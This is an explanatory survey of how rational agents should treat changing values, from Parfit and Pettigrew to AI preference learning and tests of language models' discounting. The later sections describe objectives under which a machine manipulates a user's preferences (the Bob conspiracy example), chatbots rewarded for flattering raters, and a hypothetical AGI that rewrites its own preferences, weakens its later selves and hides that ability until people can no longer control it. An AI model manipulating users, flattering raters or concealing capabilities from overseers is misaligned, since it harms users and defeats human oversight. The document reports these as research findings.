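Someone who has received a promise can usually release the person who made it. Parfit thinks this holds even if the promise was meant to rule out release, just as troops should obey a general's order to retreat even if he earlier told them to ignore such an order. A smoker who begs for the cigarettes he asked a friend to withhold is an exception, because craving clouds his judgement. But the middle-aged nobleman may be thinking clearly. Parfit suggests that his wife can still refuse if she sees the young man she married as an earlier self, who can no more release her now than if he had died.

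This explains why she might keep her promise, but not whether the young man was right to ask for it. He was overruling someone who would bear the loss and think him naive.

### Present aims and equal concern

On what Parfit calls the present-aim theory, what people have most reason to do depends on what they want or value when they act. The simplest version counts their actual desires. Another counts what they would want if they knew the relevant facts and thought clearly. Parfit prefers a third, on which some desires are irrational and provide no reason to act, while others may be rationally required. On the simplest version, the young man should sign the document and the older man should try to get it revoked, so the theory guides each self without resolving their conflict.

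Its main rival is the view that a rational person is equally concerned for all parts of their life, which Parfit discusses through the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Sidgwick thought that a good life is a happy one, and for someone who believes this, changing values are no special problem. The nobleman can estimate how happy he would be each year with and without the land, and count every year equally. (Sidgwick thought it equally rational to aim at everyone's happiness, including the peasants', and found no way to decide between the two aims.)

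The difficulty arises if a good life is one that fulfils a person's desires or ideals. Bricker (1980) points out in *Prudence* that to judge a whole life this way, we need to know the person's idea of the good, which may differ radically at different times.

Parfit tests equal concern with an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A young man values spontaneity, risk and strong emotions, but expects that in twenty years he will value security, status and wealth. If he gives equal weight to both sets of values, he should avoid signing political petitions that might embarrass him later. Nagel thought the man could either treat all these values as preferences, like tastes in food, and keep his options open, or, if he is convinced that the later values are worthless, give them no weight.

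Parfit argues that only the second response makes sense if the young man thinks some values are better justified than others. If he believes that justice matters more than money, he cannot give the opposite view equal weight just because he will hold it one day. Similarly, a person's prediction that they will stop believing a claim is no reason for them to believe it less now.

A defender of equal concern might reply that it is arrogant to assume one's present values are the right ones. Parfit answers that if the young man should give weight to his later values because they may be right, he should give as much weight to the values of anyone else who is as likely to be right. If he may instead favour his own values because they are his, he may also favour his present values because they are his now. Neither reason supports giving equal weight to all his own values and none to anyone else's.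 Parfit's argument is convincing for moral and political ideals, but it gives the novelist little reason to deny her later self a garden.

### Timeless reasons

Nagel held that reasons are timeless. On his view, someone who will need to speak Italian next month has a reason to study it now, whether or not they want to. MacIntosh (2001), in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, contrasts this with David Hume's view that reasons come from desires and so can vary between people and over one person's life.

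Nagel's view is persuasive about later needs, but it does not resolve conflicts between values. As Parfit notes, someone who tries to follow timelessly valid values can follow only the ones they now believe are valid. The young nobleman believes that, at every date, the peasants should have the land, and the older man may believe just as firmly that they should not.

Nor does it help to say that the man now and the man later are the same person. *Nagel's Internalism* argues that people can change their minds about centrally important matters and remain who they are. So even if I will be the same person later, my later interests need not be my interests now.

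### Later selves as other people

Hedden goes further in *Time-slice rationality*, arguing that when we judge rationality, the relationship between one person's selves at different times is not importantly different from the relationship between separate people. Lenman explains in *Reasons without Humans* that, on this view, each requirement of rationality concerns only a single time, and people's beliefs about their own attitudes at other times should affect them in the same way as their beliefs about other people's attitudes.

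On this view, the young nobleman can treat his older self as he would a neighbour. He may care about the neighbour's happiness, and he may take the neighbour's opinions as evidence if he thinks them well informed. But he can act against the neighbour's wishes without being irrational.

The obvious objection is that most goals take time to achieve. A review of Hedden's book, *Reasons without Persons*, gives the example of a university degree, which seems to require a stable commitment to a course of study. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that at least one requirement of rationality applies across time, namely the requirement to fill in the details of one's partial plans. For example, someone who decides to get a degree but never chooses a subject is making a mistake, even if nothing is wrong with their attitudes at any one moment.

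In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard argues that even if no deep fact makes me the same person as my later self, I have practical reasons to regard us as one agent. People already have to act as one agent at any single moment, since they have conflicting motives and only one body to act with. This is a good reason to cooperate with later selves on shared projects, but it is less help to the nobleman, whose later self rejects the project.

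### Two selves and two careers

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a group made up of the person's selves at different times. The present self decides for the group and should choose the option with the highest weighted average of the selves' utilities, where each self judges the life it would be living under that option.

One of Pettigrew's examples is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She values conformity a little more than self-direction, but conservation suits her better because it allows some self-direction, while police work allows very little. However, people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and if she joins the police she will probably come to value conformity even more and love the work. Pettigrew also includes a past self who agrees with the present one, so we can treat them as one self.

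| Career | Utility for present self | Utility for later self |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | 6 | 6 |
| Police | 2 | 18 |

Let w be the later self's share of the weight. Conservation is worth 6 whatever w is. The police career is worth

(1 − w) × 2 + w × 18 = 2 + 16w,

which is more than 6 if w is above one quarter.

| Later self's share (w) | Police | Conservation | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | Conservation |
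| 0.10 | 3.6 | 6.0 | Conservation |
| 0.25 | 6.0 | 6.0 | Either |
| 0.50 | 10.0 | 6.0 | Police |

The facts about the two careers are the same in every row, so the verdict depends entirely on w. The comparison assumes that both selves measure utility on the same scale, as does summing the selves' discounted values.

Pettigrew rejects equal weights because of cases with the same structure but higher stakes. Suppose someone in an unjust society can either work to make it less unjust, which all their selves would value at 6, or learn to approve of it. Their present self values living with the injustice at 2, but a later self who approved of it would value the same life at 18. Equal weights imply that they should learn to approve of it. Pettigrew finds this conclusion monstrous, and compares milder cases to "selling out".

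To avoid this result, Pettigrew gives more weight to selves who are more closely connected to the present one. Selves can be connected by shared memories and beliefs, by similar values, or by sacrifices one made that benefit the other. A future Aneri who has come to love police work has values far from the present Aneri's, so she gets less weight.

But the weight has to fall quickly enough. If the later police officer values her career at k instead of 18, Aneri should join the police if the weight w is above 4/(k − 2). When k rises from 18 to 102, this threshold falls from 25 per cent to 4 per cent. Pettigrew expects the lower weight to balance the more extreme utility, but whether it does depends on how we measure the distance between values. If w were 1/√(k − 2), it would fall only from 25 per cent to 10 per cent. It would then be above the threshold, and Aneri would join the police because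 her later values would be so extreme.

Connectedness also depends on who is choosing. Suppose the young nobleman values giving the land away at 10 and keeping it at 0, the older one values giving it away at 0 and keeping it at 10, and each gives his own values 70 per cent of the weight. After weighting, the young man values giving at 7 and keeping at 3, and the older man values giving at 3 and keeping at 7. The weighted average gives each of them a reason to consider the other, but they still disagree, so the agent is dynamically inconsistent. Pettigrew accepts that others may be able to exploit such an agent, but denies that this makes the agent irrational.

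### When the choice creates the later self

Aneri's choice partly determines which later self will exist. Bykvist asks whether someone in this position should consult the self before the change or the self the change creates. Consulting the later self is difficult because different choices create different selves, and each may dislike its own life.

*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* gives the example of a person considering marriage. If they marry, they will adopt such high standards for marriage that they will prefer to be single. If they stay single, their standards will be lower and they will prefer to be married.

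| | Value of married life | Value of single life |
|---|---|---|
| Self who marries | 6 | 8 |
| Self who stays single | 5 | 3 |

Each self prefers the life it doesn't have. Krister Bykvist argues in *Prudence for Changing Selves* that it is irrelevant how people would have felt about a life they never led. We can therefore ignore the 8 and the 5, which are the selves' ratings of the lives they don't have, and compare the 6 with the 3, which favours marriage. McKerlie (2007) agrees that prudence favours creating the self with the higher well-being.

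Pettigrew makes the same comparison but also counts the present self. This helps to explain why "I'll be glad I did it" can be a bad reason. Suppose a woman has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. If she conceives now, she will love that child and be glad she didn't wait. But if she waits, she will be just as glad of the child she has then. Since her later selves would be equally satisfied either way, her present preference for waiting decides what she should do.

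Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, questions whether we can always ignore what one self thinks of another's life. Bykvist holds that how well off someone is at a given time depends only on their attitudes at that time towards that time, although their other attitudes may affect the value of their life as a whole. Moreno replies that this is plausible only when the other attitudes are hypothetical. Someone who loves grapes but expects to dislike them in old age doesn't mind if their older self has none, because loving grapes means only that they would enjoy them now. But someone can also care now about what will happen later, and whether they get what they care about then depends on what happens later.

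This distinction separates many tastes from ideals. The young nobleman would give the land away if he owned it today, but he also wants the peasants to have it when he is fifty, so he has a stake in that year that the grape lover lacks.

### Pills and persuasion

A pill could in principle change Aneri's values faster than police training does. Pettigrew imagines a harmless example in which a diner chooses between two menus. The first serves lemon sorbet and comes with a pill that makes the diner love sorbet, but love dark chocolate ice cream even more. The second serves dark chocolate ice cream and comes with a pill that makes the diner hate both desserts, but hate the ice cream slightly less. The first menu is clearly better, even though a diner who chooses it will wish the dessert were ice cream.

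Suppose a pill would make the young nobleman indifferent to the peasants and delighted with his estates. He would refuse it today, but if he took it, he would be grateful tomorrow. He should take it if only the satisfaction of the self it creates counts. He should refuse it on the present-aim theory, and under Pettigrew's rule the answer depends on the weights. Pettigrew considers giving no weight to selves whose values are impermissible, but this would not apply to people who give up decent values for other decent ones that are easier to satisfy.

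The same problem affects persuasion by others. Defenders of nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option, often test them by asking whether the people affected approve. Pettigrew discusses L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein's objection that if a nudge leads someone to an experience that changes their values, such as parenthood, they may approve of the nudge only because their values have changed. Later approval is therefore poor evidence that an influence was legitimate, since thorough manipulation would produce it too.

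### Wishes that a person no longer has

If later values count, earlier ones may count too. Parfit points out that some desires are conditional on our still having them later. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises probably wants to do so only if they still feel like it then. Other desires don't have this condition. A traveller may hope that a stranger on a train achieves her ambitions, even though he knows he will soon stop thinking about her.

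Parfit imagines spending fifty years working and paying to save Venice, and then ceasing to care about it. If every desire counted equally, regardless of when he had it, the fifty-year desire could outweigh everything he wants in the few years he has left. He would then have to keep paying for something he no longer wants. A defender of equal concern can avoid this by ignoring past desires, but can then no longer claim that the timing of a desire never matters.

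Some might say that people can ignore desires they lost by changing their minds about what is worthwhile. But this doesn't cover Parfit's desire to be a poet, which he had from the age of 7 to 24 and lost without coming to think less of poetry.

The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it strange to base any decision on what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew disagrees, at least where past selves made sacrifices. In his example, Blandine gave up time with her friends for years to practise music and study at school, because she hoped to join a band. She has now lost interest in music and wants to study physics, which she can do only because of that work. Pettigrew compares her to a woman deciding whether to go to university after her grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her. He argues that the woman may reasonably give some weight to her late grandmother's wishes, and may even have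 a duty to. He thinks the same is true of Blandine and her past selves.

One objection is that the grandmother kept her values until she died, whereas Blandine abandoned hers. Pettigrew replies that if we think of a person as a group of selves, Blandine's past selves also kept their values for as long as they existed. Even so, the principle would give the nobleman's older self little reason to heed his younger self's values. The young nobleman inherits the land rather than working for it, so his older self owes him no obvious debt.

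### Values that improve with learning

Someone who expects to grow wiser has good reason to listen to their later selves. But if they can predict a particular change and think it would be an improvement, then, as Parfit observes, they have in effect already changed their mind. Someone who expects their judgement to get worse has reason to distrust their later selves. Parfit notes that many poets choose worse and worse poems for successive editions of their selected works, and a poet who expects this should trust their earlier judgement.

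People can also trust their later judgement without knowing what it will be, as a patient may trust a doctor before hearing the diagnosis. Such trust is a reason to postpone irreversible decisions. The nobleman has less reason to wait, because he can predict the change and thinks it will be a corruption.

How far this reasoning applies depends on what values are. Pettigrew thinks a decision maker needs to use only their present beliefs about the facts, because these should already take account of any evidence from past or expected beliefs. If values were beliefs about what is objectively good, the same would apply to them, and later values would matter only as evidence. Pettigrew instead treats values as subjective, so the later self's utilities need their own weight even if the present self has nothing to learn from them.

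People sometimes welcome a change in their values that does not come from learning. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to value it slightly less. Giang expects that spending more time with his friend Gail will move his preferences towards hers, so he has a reason to spend that time with her, even though his later self won't know any more facts.

### Is it irrational to care less about later selves?

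A present self might give a later self little weight because of the later self's values, or simply because it is later. People have long disputed whether the second reason can be rational. Callender (2022), in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*, notes that philosophers usually call discounting the future irrational, while economists often accept exponential discounting.

Callender argues that the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Exponential discounters rank two rewards the same way no matter how far off both are, so economists who accept only this form of discounting also reject preferences that change just because time passes. By the same standard, they should reject the common tendency to care less about a pain once it is over. Callender leaves open whether it is irrational to care about how far things are from the present.

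In *Rationality and Time Bias*, Podgorski (2025) doubts most of the main arguments on both sides. Podgorski begins with Garfield, a man who would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than with anaesthetic on a Monday, even though pain feels the same to him on both days. The natural objection is that rational preferences do not depend on arbitrary differences such as the day of the week.

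But followers of Hume deny that basic preferences need reasons, and Garfield's preferences do not contradict one another. Podgorski explains that the objection works only if rationality requires people to justify their preferences as well as keep them coherent. Someone who cares less about next year than about today can make the same defence. People can also rationally value a later pleasure less because it may not happen. A restaurant voucher for next year is worth less if one's tastes may change before then, but the reason is the uncertainty rather than the delay itself.

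Parfit thinks that people need not be irrational to care less about a later self who is less closely connected to them psychologically. A boy who starts smoking may care little about the man who could die painfully from it fifty years later. Parfit thinks that starting to smoke is still morally wrong, because people should not do to their later selves what it would be wrong to do to others. So a self can give its successors' values little weight and still have a duty not to harm those successors. The young nobleman leaves his older self poorer, but it is not clear that he owes that older self estates he believes should belong to the peasants.

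### Values in the long run

Over a long enough time, these views lead to very different values. On the present-aim theory, a self usually has reason to preserve what it cares about, so it will bind its successors if it can. People who believe in timeless reasons will also try to preserve the values they think valid, but they have reason to leave room for correction. If the aim is to create satisfied selves, no value is worth preserving for its own sake, and people should move towards whichever values are easiest to satisfy. Pettigrew's weights allow gradual change but discourage sudden leaps. On Hedden's view, rationality requires a self to preserve its values or defer to its successors only to the extent that its present attitudes support doing so.

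Most people would probably accept some changes of value and resist others. The cases above suggest several tests for telling them apart, but each has a weakness.

| A change is acceptable if … | Example that passes | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| the later self approves of it | Aneri's police training | Successful manipulation also passes |
| the present self approves of it | Giang's friendship with Gail | People with bad values can block improvements |
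| it comes from new facts or clearer thinking | Learning how the peasants live | Parenthood and other experiences change values without an argument |
| the new values are close to the old ones | A slightly less radical nobleman | Small changes add up |

It may work better for the present self to approve the process of change without knowing the result. The young nobleman could agree to have his mind changed about the land by talks with peasants and economists, but not by the comforts of owning it. His wife could then consent to revoke the document only if his mind had changed in a way he had approved. This would let him learn but rule out the pill. However, he would still use his present values to decide which influences count as learning and which as corruption, and his older self might disagree about that too.

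Gradual change is harder to deal with. Suppose the nobleman's socialism starts at 100 on a scale of 0 to 100, and each of his selves accepts any change of up to 10 points. After ten such changes he could have no socialist ideals left, even though every self approved of the next. Requiring the first self to approve the whole path would prevent this, but it would also give a twenty-year-old a veto over what he will value at seventy. If each self only has to approve the next step, every self has a say, but nothing limits how far his values can eventually move.

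## How should a machine act for people whose preferences change?

A machine that chooses on someone's behalf has to work out what they want, usually from what they have done before. Most methods assume that people do what is best for them, apart from random slips. A machine using such a method would infer that someone who smokes every day wants to smoke, even if they wish they could quit.

### The café and the doughnut shop

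*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) was an early attempt to allow for inconsistency. In its main example, Alice is looking for somewhere to eat. She heads for a vegetarian café, but just before she gets there she passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Another branch of the shop was slightly closer to where she started, so if she had wanted a doughnut all along, she took a longer route than she needed to.

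Present bias would explain the walk. Suppose Alice multiplies the value of food d steps away by 1/(1 + d). The two doughnut shops are 5 and 6 steps from her starting point and the café is 7. A doughnut is worth 10 to her and a meal at the café 16. At the start she values the café at 2.00 and the closer doughnut shop at 1.67, so she heads for the café. At the door of the second shop she values the doughnut at 10 and the café, now one step away, at 8. If Alice is naive and discounts in this way, the café must be worth at least 13.3 to her, or she would have gone to the closer doughnut shop, and at most 20, or she would have resisted the second one.

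A sophisticated person with the same preferences, whom Evans and colleagues call Beth, takes a longer route that avoids the second shop. If that route takes 8 steps, she values it at 1.78 at the start, still more than the closer doughnut shop.

Evans and colleagues wrote a program that infers the reasons for Alice's walk from her route. It considers many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discount rates, foresight and random error, and calculates how likely each makes the observed route. Present bias is only one possible explanation. Alice might not have known that the closer shop was open, or she might like the second one better. People who saw her walk without any background information gave these explanations more often than temptation.

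In another test, a diner ended up at the doughnut shop twice and took the long route to the café once. A program that ignored inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the detour as a mistake. The program that allowed for inconsistency put the probability that the diner preferred the café at 0.59, and 54 per cent of 50 human judges agreed. Both figures are close to a half, so the main benefit of allowing for inconsistency was avoiding a confident conclusion from a count of visits.

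The program also assumes an answer to the dispute about whose valuation should count, because it defines a preference as the value of the food before discounting. A machine that acted on its results would therefore send Alice to the café even while she stood at the door of the doughnut shop.

### What behaviour cannot reveal

More observations of the same kind would not always settle the matter. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) study how much anyone could learn from unlimited data on an inconsistent person's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's rewards from its actions.

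Their example is a gym membership. Buying it is worth −1, exercising at the next step is worth −16, and the benefit one step later is worth 30. If value k steps away is discounted by 1/(1 + k), the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start, so the person prefers it to going home. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, and they would rather go home. A naive person buys the membership and never uses it. A sophisticated person doesn't buy it. A resolute person buys it and exercises as first planned.

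A second person could behave exactly like the naive one for a different reason. This person enjoys being a member, slightly dislikes exercise and gets no later benefit from it.

| | Buying | Exercising | Later benefit | Best plan at the start | Exercising, once a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | −1 | −16 | 30 | 1 | −1 |
| Second person | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Both people prefer buying a membership to going home by 1 unit, and once they have joined, both prefer going home to exercising by 1 unit. Even if they sometimes make mistakes, but fewer when more is at stake, both will make the same mistakes at the same rate. But a helper who counts all steps equally should urge the first person to exercise, for a total of 13, and leave the second alone.

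Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity is almost universal. It arises in any environment that ends after a limited number of steps and in which at least one choice affects what happens next. For any set of rewards in such an environment, there is another set that produces the same behaviour under the person's own discount function, but different behaviour under any given discount function that weighs the next step differently. Even an observer who knows exactly how the person discounts can therefore predict only what the person will do, not what they would do if they discounted differently.

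The theorem also covers people whose preferences are consistent over time, but a helper can avoid the problem for them by adopting their discount factor. When a person's preferences are inconsistent, the helper also has to decide whether to act as the resolute, the naive or the sophisticated version of that person would.

The theorem applies to one environment at a time, so a change of circumstances can help tell the two people apart. If the gym sold a membership that nobody could use, the second person would still buy it and the first would not.

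### Eight objectives for a machine

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask what a machine should maximise if it knows what a person wants at every date and how its own actions would change those wants. In one of their examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. At each step, an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out, which makes her energised at the next step, or do nothing, which leaves her tired or lets her become tired again.

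| | Value of doing nothing | Value of a nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Diana when tired | 10 | −100 |
| Diana when energised | −100 | 100 |

Each version of Diana applies her own row to every step, including those when she will feel differently. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows what a machine should do under each objective over ten steps if Diana starts out tired.

| What the machine maximises | Best policy | Its value | Value of the opposite policy |
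|---|---|---|---|
| Her initial preferences, applied to every step | Never nudge | 100 | −1,000 |
| The preferences she has at each step | Always nudge | 800 | 100 |
| Her final preferences, applied to every step | Always nudge | 1,000 | 100 |
| The preferences she would have had without the machine | Never nudge | 100 | −1,000 |
| Her preferences at each step, without changing how they develop | Never nudge | 100 | not allowed |
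| Her current preferences about the present step only | Never nudge | 10 a step | −100 a step |
| One set of preferences chosen as the right one | Depends on the choice | – | – |
| An improvement on doing nothing by every set of preferences | Never nudge | – | not allowed |

Many people would say that Diana should get her workout. Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same mathematical structure. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but if a machine shows them to him, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want to see more. A machine that follows the second or third objective gets Diana off the sofa, but it also turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Under the objectives that protect Bob, Diana stays on the sofa, although a designer could avoid this by choosing a different set of preferences as the right one for each of them.

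Carroll and colleagues conclude that if we think Diana should be nudged and Bob should not, no general rule based only on these numbers can be right in both cases. A designer could add more information, such as the fact that Diana is only tired while the machine would be misleading Bob. They accept this but doubt that anyone could list every such fact for a machine that deals with many kinds of influence. Their model also has no direct way to express approval of a process of change, such as the talks with peasants and economists that the young nobleman might accept.

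### Why the cautious objectives also fail

Whether using someone's initial preferences prevents manipulation depends on when the machine learns them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, the machine will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and will convert him again if he stops believing them. Asking him again from time to time what he wants may not help, because he will say he wants more of them.

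Optimizing for someone's initial preferences can lead a machine to change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. A machine could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life. According to his initial preferences, the machine should push him into poetry and keep him there. Using the preferences he would have had without the machine gives the same result, because he would have kept his ambition.

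Looking only one step ahead prevents some manipulation. Over two steps, nudging Diana twice is worth −100 + 100 = 0 by the preferences she has at each step, and leaving her alone is worth 20. Over three steps the values are 100 and 30, so nudging becomes worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues prove that a machine with this objective and a long enough horizon will cause a permanent change of preferences if the change leads to a higher average reward. Maximising average reward directly has the same effect, because the single loss of 100 becomes negligible in a long-run average.

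But a short horizon encourages other kinds of influence. Clickbait gets more attention at first but makes users trust the recommendations less over time. A system optimized only for the next click will keep serving it, whereas a longer horizon can discourage clickbait by including the later loss of trust.

The last objective in the table applies the Pareto principle to every set of preferences the person could come to have. A machine may influence the person only if the result doesn't rank below doing nothing under any of these sets. If tired Diana valued a nudge at 15 instead of −100, the trainer could nudge her. With the original numbers, even one nudge makes the plan worse than doing nothing under her tired preferences, so the trainer has to do nothing.

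Carroll and colleagues argue that existing systems come close to some of these objectives. Training a recommender system on clicks rewards it for showing whatever the user likes at each moment. Chatbot developers often train on people's ratings of finished answers. This resembles using final preferences, so it rewards a chatbot for winning its raters over by flattery. These comparisons rest on simplifying assumptions, but they suggest that a developer who never thinks about how preferences change still chooses an objective that determines how the system treats those changes.

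### Machines that disagree with their later selves

A machine's own preferences can also be inconsistent. In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) think an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical machine with abilities as broad as a person's, could acquire inconsistent preferences by copying ours. They also expect almost any unplanned process to produce such preferences, since most discount functions are inconsistent. The second argument is weak because training does not pick discount functions at random.

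Their example uses the same discount function as the gym example, with one step per day. On Monday the machine learns that on Tuesday it can choose between 16 units that day and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday these are worth 8 and 10, so it prefers to wait. On Tuesday they will be worth 16 and 15, so it will take the 16.

People can do little about this except bind themselves, but a machine might be able to rewrite its own preferences. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest it could replace the weight 1/(1 + k) with 1/(1 + k + m), where m is the time since the change. If it does this on Monday, then on Tuesday m = 1 and the two options are worth 8 and 10, so it waits. This amounts to measuring the hyperbolic curve from a fixed date, which is time-consistent under Lattimore and Hutter's theorem.

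The result depends on when the machine rewrites the preferences. If it waits until Tuesday, m is 0 that day and it takes the 16. The first self able to rewrite the preferences therefore decides for all the later ones.

Miller and Yampolskiy argue that a machine with time-inconsistent preferences would see its later selves partly as other agents, and might alter their preferences to make them cooperate. Researchers often assume instead that an advanced machine would protect its goals from change. The machine could also control its later selves by leaving them with less intelligence, fewer resources or worse information. A weakened self might follow the old plan because it knew that its predecessor had been better at making decisions. Weakening later selves would be risky, however, if they faced a situation that the plan did not cover.

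Miller and Yampolskiy also give reasons why a machine might leave its preferences alone, at least for a time. Its designers may have prevented such changes, or it may dislike changing itself. It may be in a hurry to gain resources. It may also want to hide its ability to rewrite itself until people can no longer control it, so a machine that has not changed its preferences may still want to.

The last reason is that the new weights depend on elapsed time, which passes more slowly for a fast-moving traveller. Suppose a machine sends a copy of itself to another star, and when the copy returns, 20 years have passed at home but only 5 on board. For the next year of delay, the original now multiplies value by 21/22, or about 0.95, and the copy multiplies it by 6/7, or about 0.86. If both can get 10 per cent more value by waiting a year, the original will prefer to wait and the copy will not.

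### Planning with any discount function

A designer who cannot make a machine consistent still has to decide how it should plan. Skalse and Abate prove that resolute, naive and sophisticated policies exist for every discount function if the task always ends within a fixed number of steps. Naive and sophisticated policies can depend on the present situation alone, while a resolute policy may also need to count steps, as in the example of Alice and Bob's hotel.

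A problem can have more than one sophisticated policy, and a mixture of them may not be sophisticated. Suppose the benefit of exercise in the gym example is 32 instead of 30, so that a member is indifferent between exercising and going home. In one sophisticated policy, the member exercises, so it is worth joining. In another, the member goes home, so it isn't. A policy that follows each of these half the time at every step is not sophisticated. If the member exercises half the time, joining is worth (1.67 − 1)/2 = 0.33, so the first self should always join, not just half the time. Skalse and Abate select one policy by having the machine choose among tied options with equal probability.

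### How patient are language models?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, already advise people on choices between sooner and later rewards, so researchers have begun asking the models the kinds of questions that psychologists ask people.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models a choice between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o closely followed a hyperbolic curve. Across several models, the hyperbolic curve fitted better and the exponential curve fitted worse as model size increased. *EconEvals* (2025) asked models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years, and estimated the annual interest rate that best matched their choices. No single rate can describe a hyperbolic chooser, because its rate falls as the delay grows.

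Language models also seem more patient than people. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) report discount rates (κ) below 0.005 for models, compared with about 0.013 for people. If these are daily rates, $100 in 30 days is worth at least $87 today to the models and about $72 to people. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning made a small model more present-biased and a larger one more patient.

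But a patient model can still choose badly if it ignores deadlines. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models 960 questions about investments that paid either $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years. When the deadline was between one and five years away, only the six-month investment could pay out in time. Qwen3-4B, the small model at the centre of their study, still chose the ten-year investment about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Only a few commercial models, including the Claude family, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time. The smaller Claude models relied on a simple rule that failed at longer horizons.

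Other tests found similarly unstable choices. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) told 12 models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented, then asked them to choose between small sums at different dates. The largest possible shift in a model's discount factor was 0.33, from 0.62 to 0.95. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close, and GPT-4o became less patient when told to be future-oriented. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models did not become steadily more willing to wait as the reward for waiting rose and the delay shrank.

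### Impatience or inconsistency?

These tests measure impatience, the shape of the discount function or how well a model handles a deadline. None measures consistency over time, because each test collects all its choices on a single date. The hyperbolic curve in *Utility Engineering* is evidence against stationarity in models, as the answers to Thaler's questions were in people.

Non-stationary choices may be stronger evidence of inconsistency in a language model than in a person. A person's circumstances and tastes change between two interviews, but a released model stays the same until its developer updates it. Time invariance is therefore a reasonable assumption for a model that receives the same question on two dates, and a model that is time-invariant but not stationary must be inconsistent. The assumption is weaker for a model working on a long task, because its later prompts may include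 its earlier plan, and it may follow that plan just because it is there. To test for inconsistency directly, researchers could ask a model to choose between two dated payments, tell it later in the same task that the first date had arrived, and let it choose again, with and without a record of its first answer.

There is some reason to expect models to pick up human habits. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked several families of models six classic questions about preferences. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one, and the more advanced Claude 3 Opus to four. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback is partly responsible. However, the questions covered attitudes to risk as well as time, and these models are now old.

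Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, measured how much models cared about their own payoff, other players, equality and the environment. Standard questionnaires did not reliably predict the models' choices in three games where these aims conflicted, but estimates from one game helped predict choices in the others. To make these estimates, Abels and colleagues had to separate a model's values from its discounting, its failures to plan ahead and its random errors, much as Evans and colleagues did with Alice. The questionnaires did not test time preference, but a model's answers about $100 now or $110 tomorrow could be just as unreliable for predicting whether it will finish a long task as planned.
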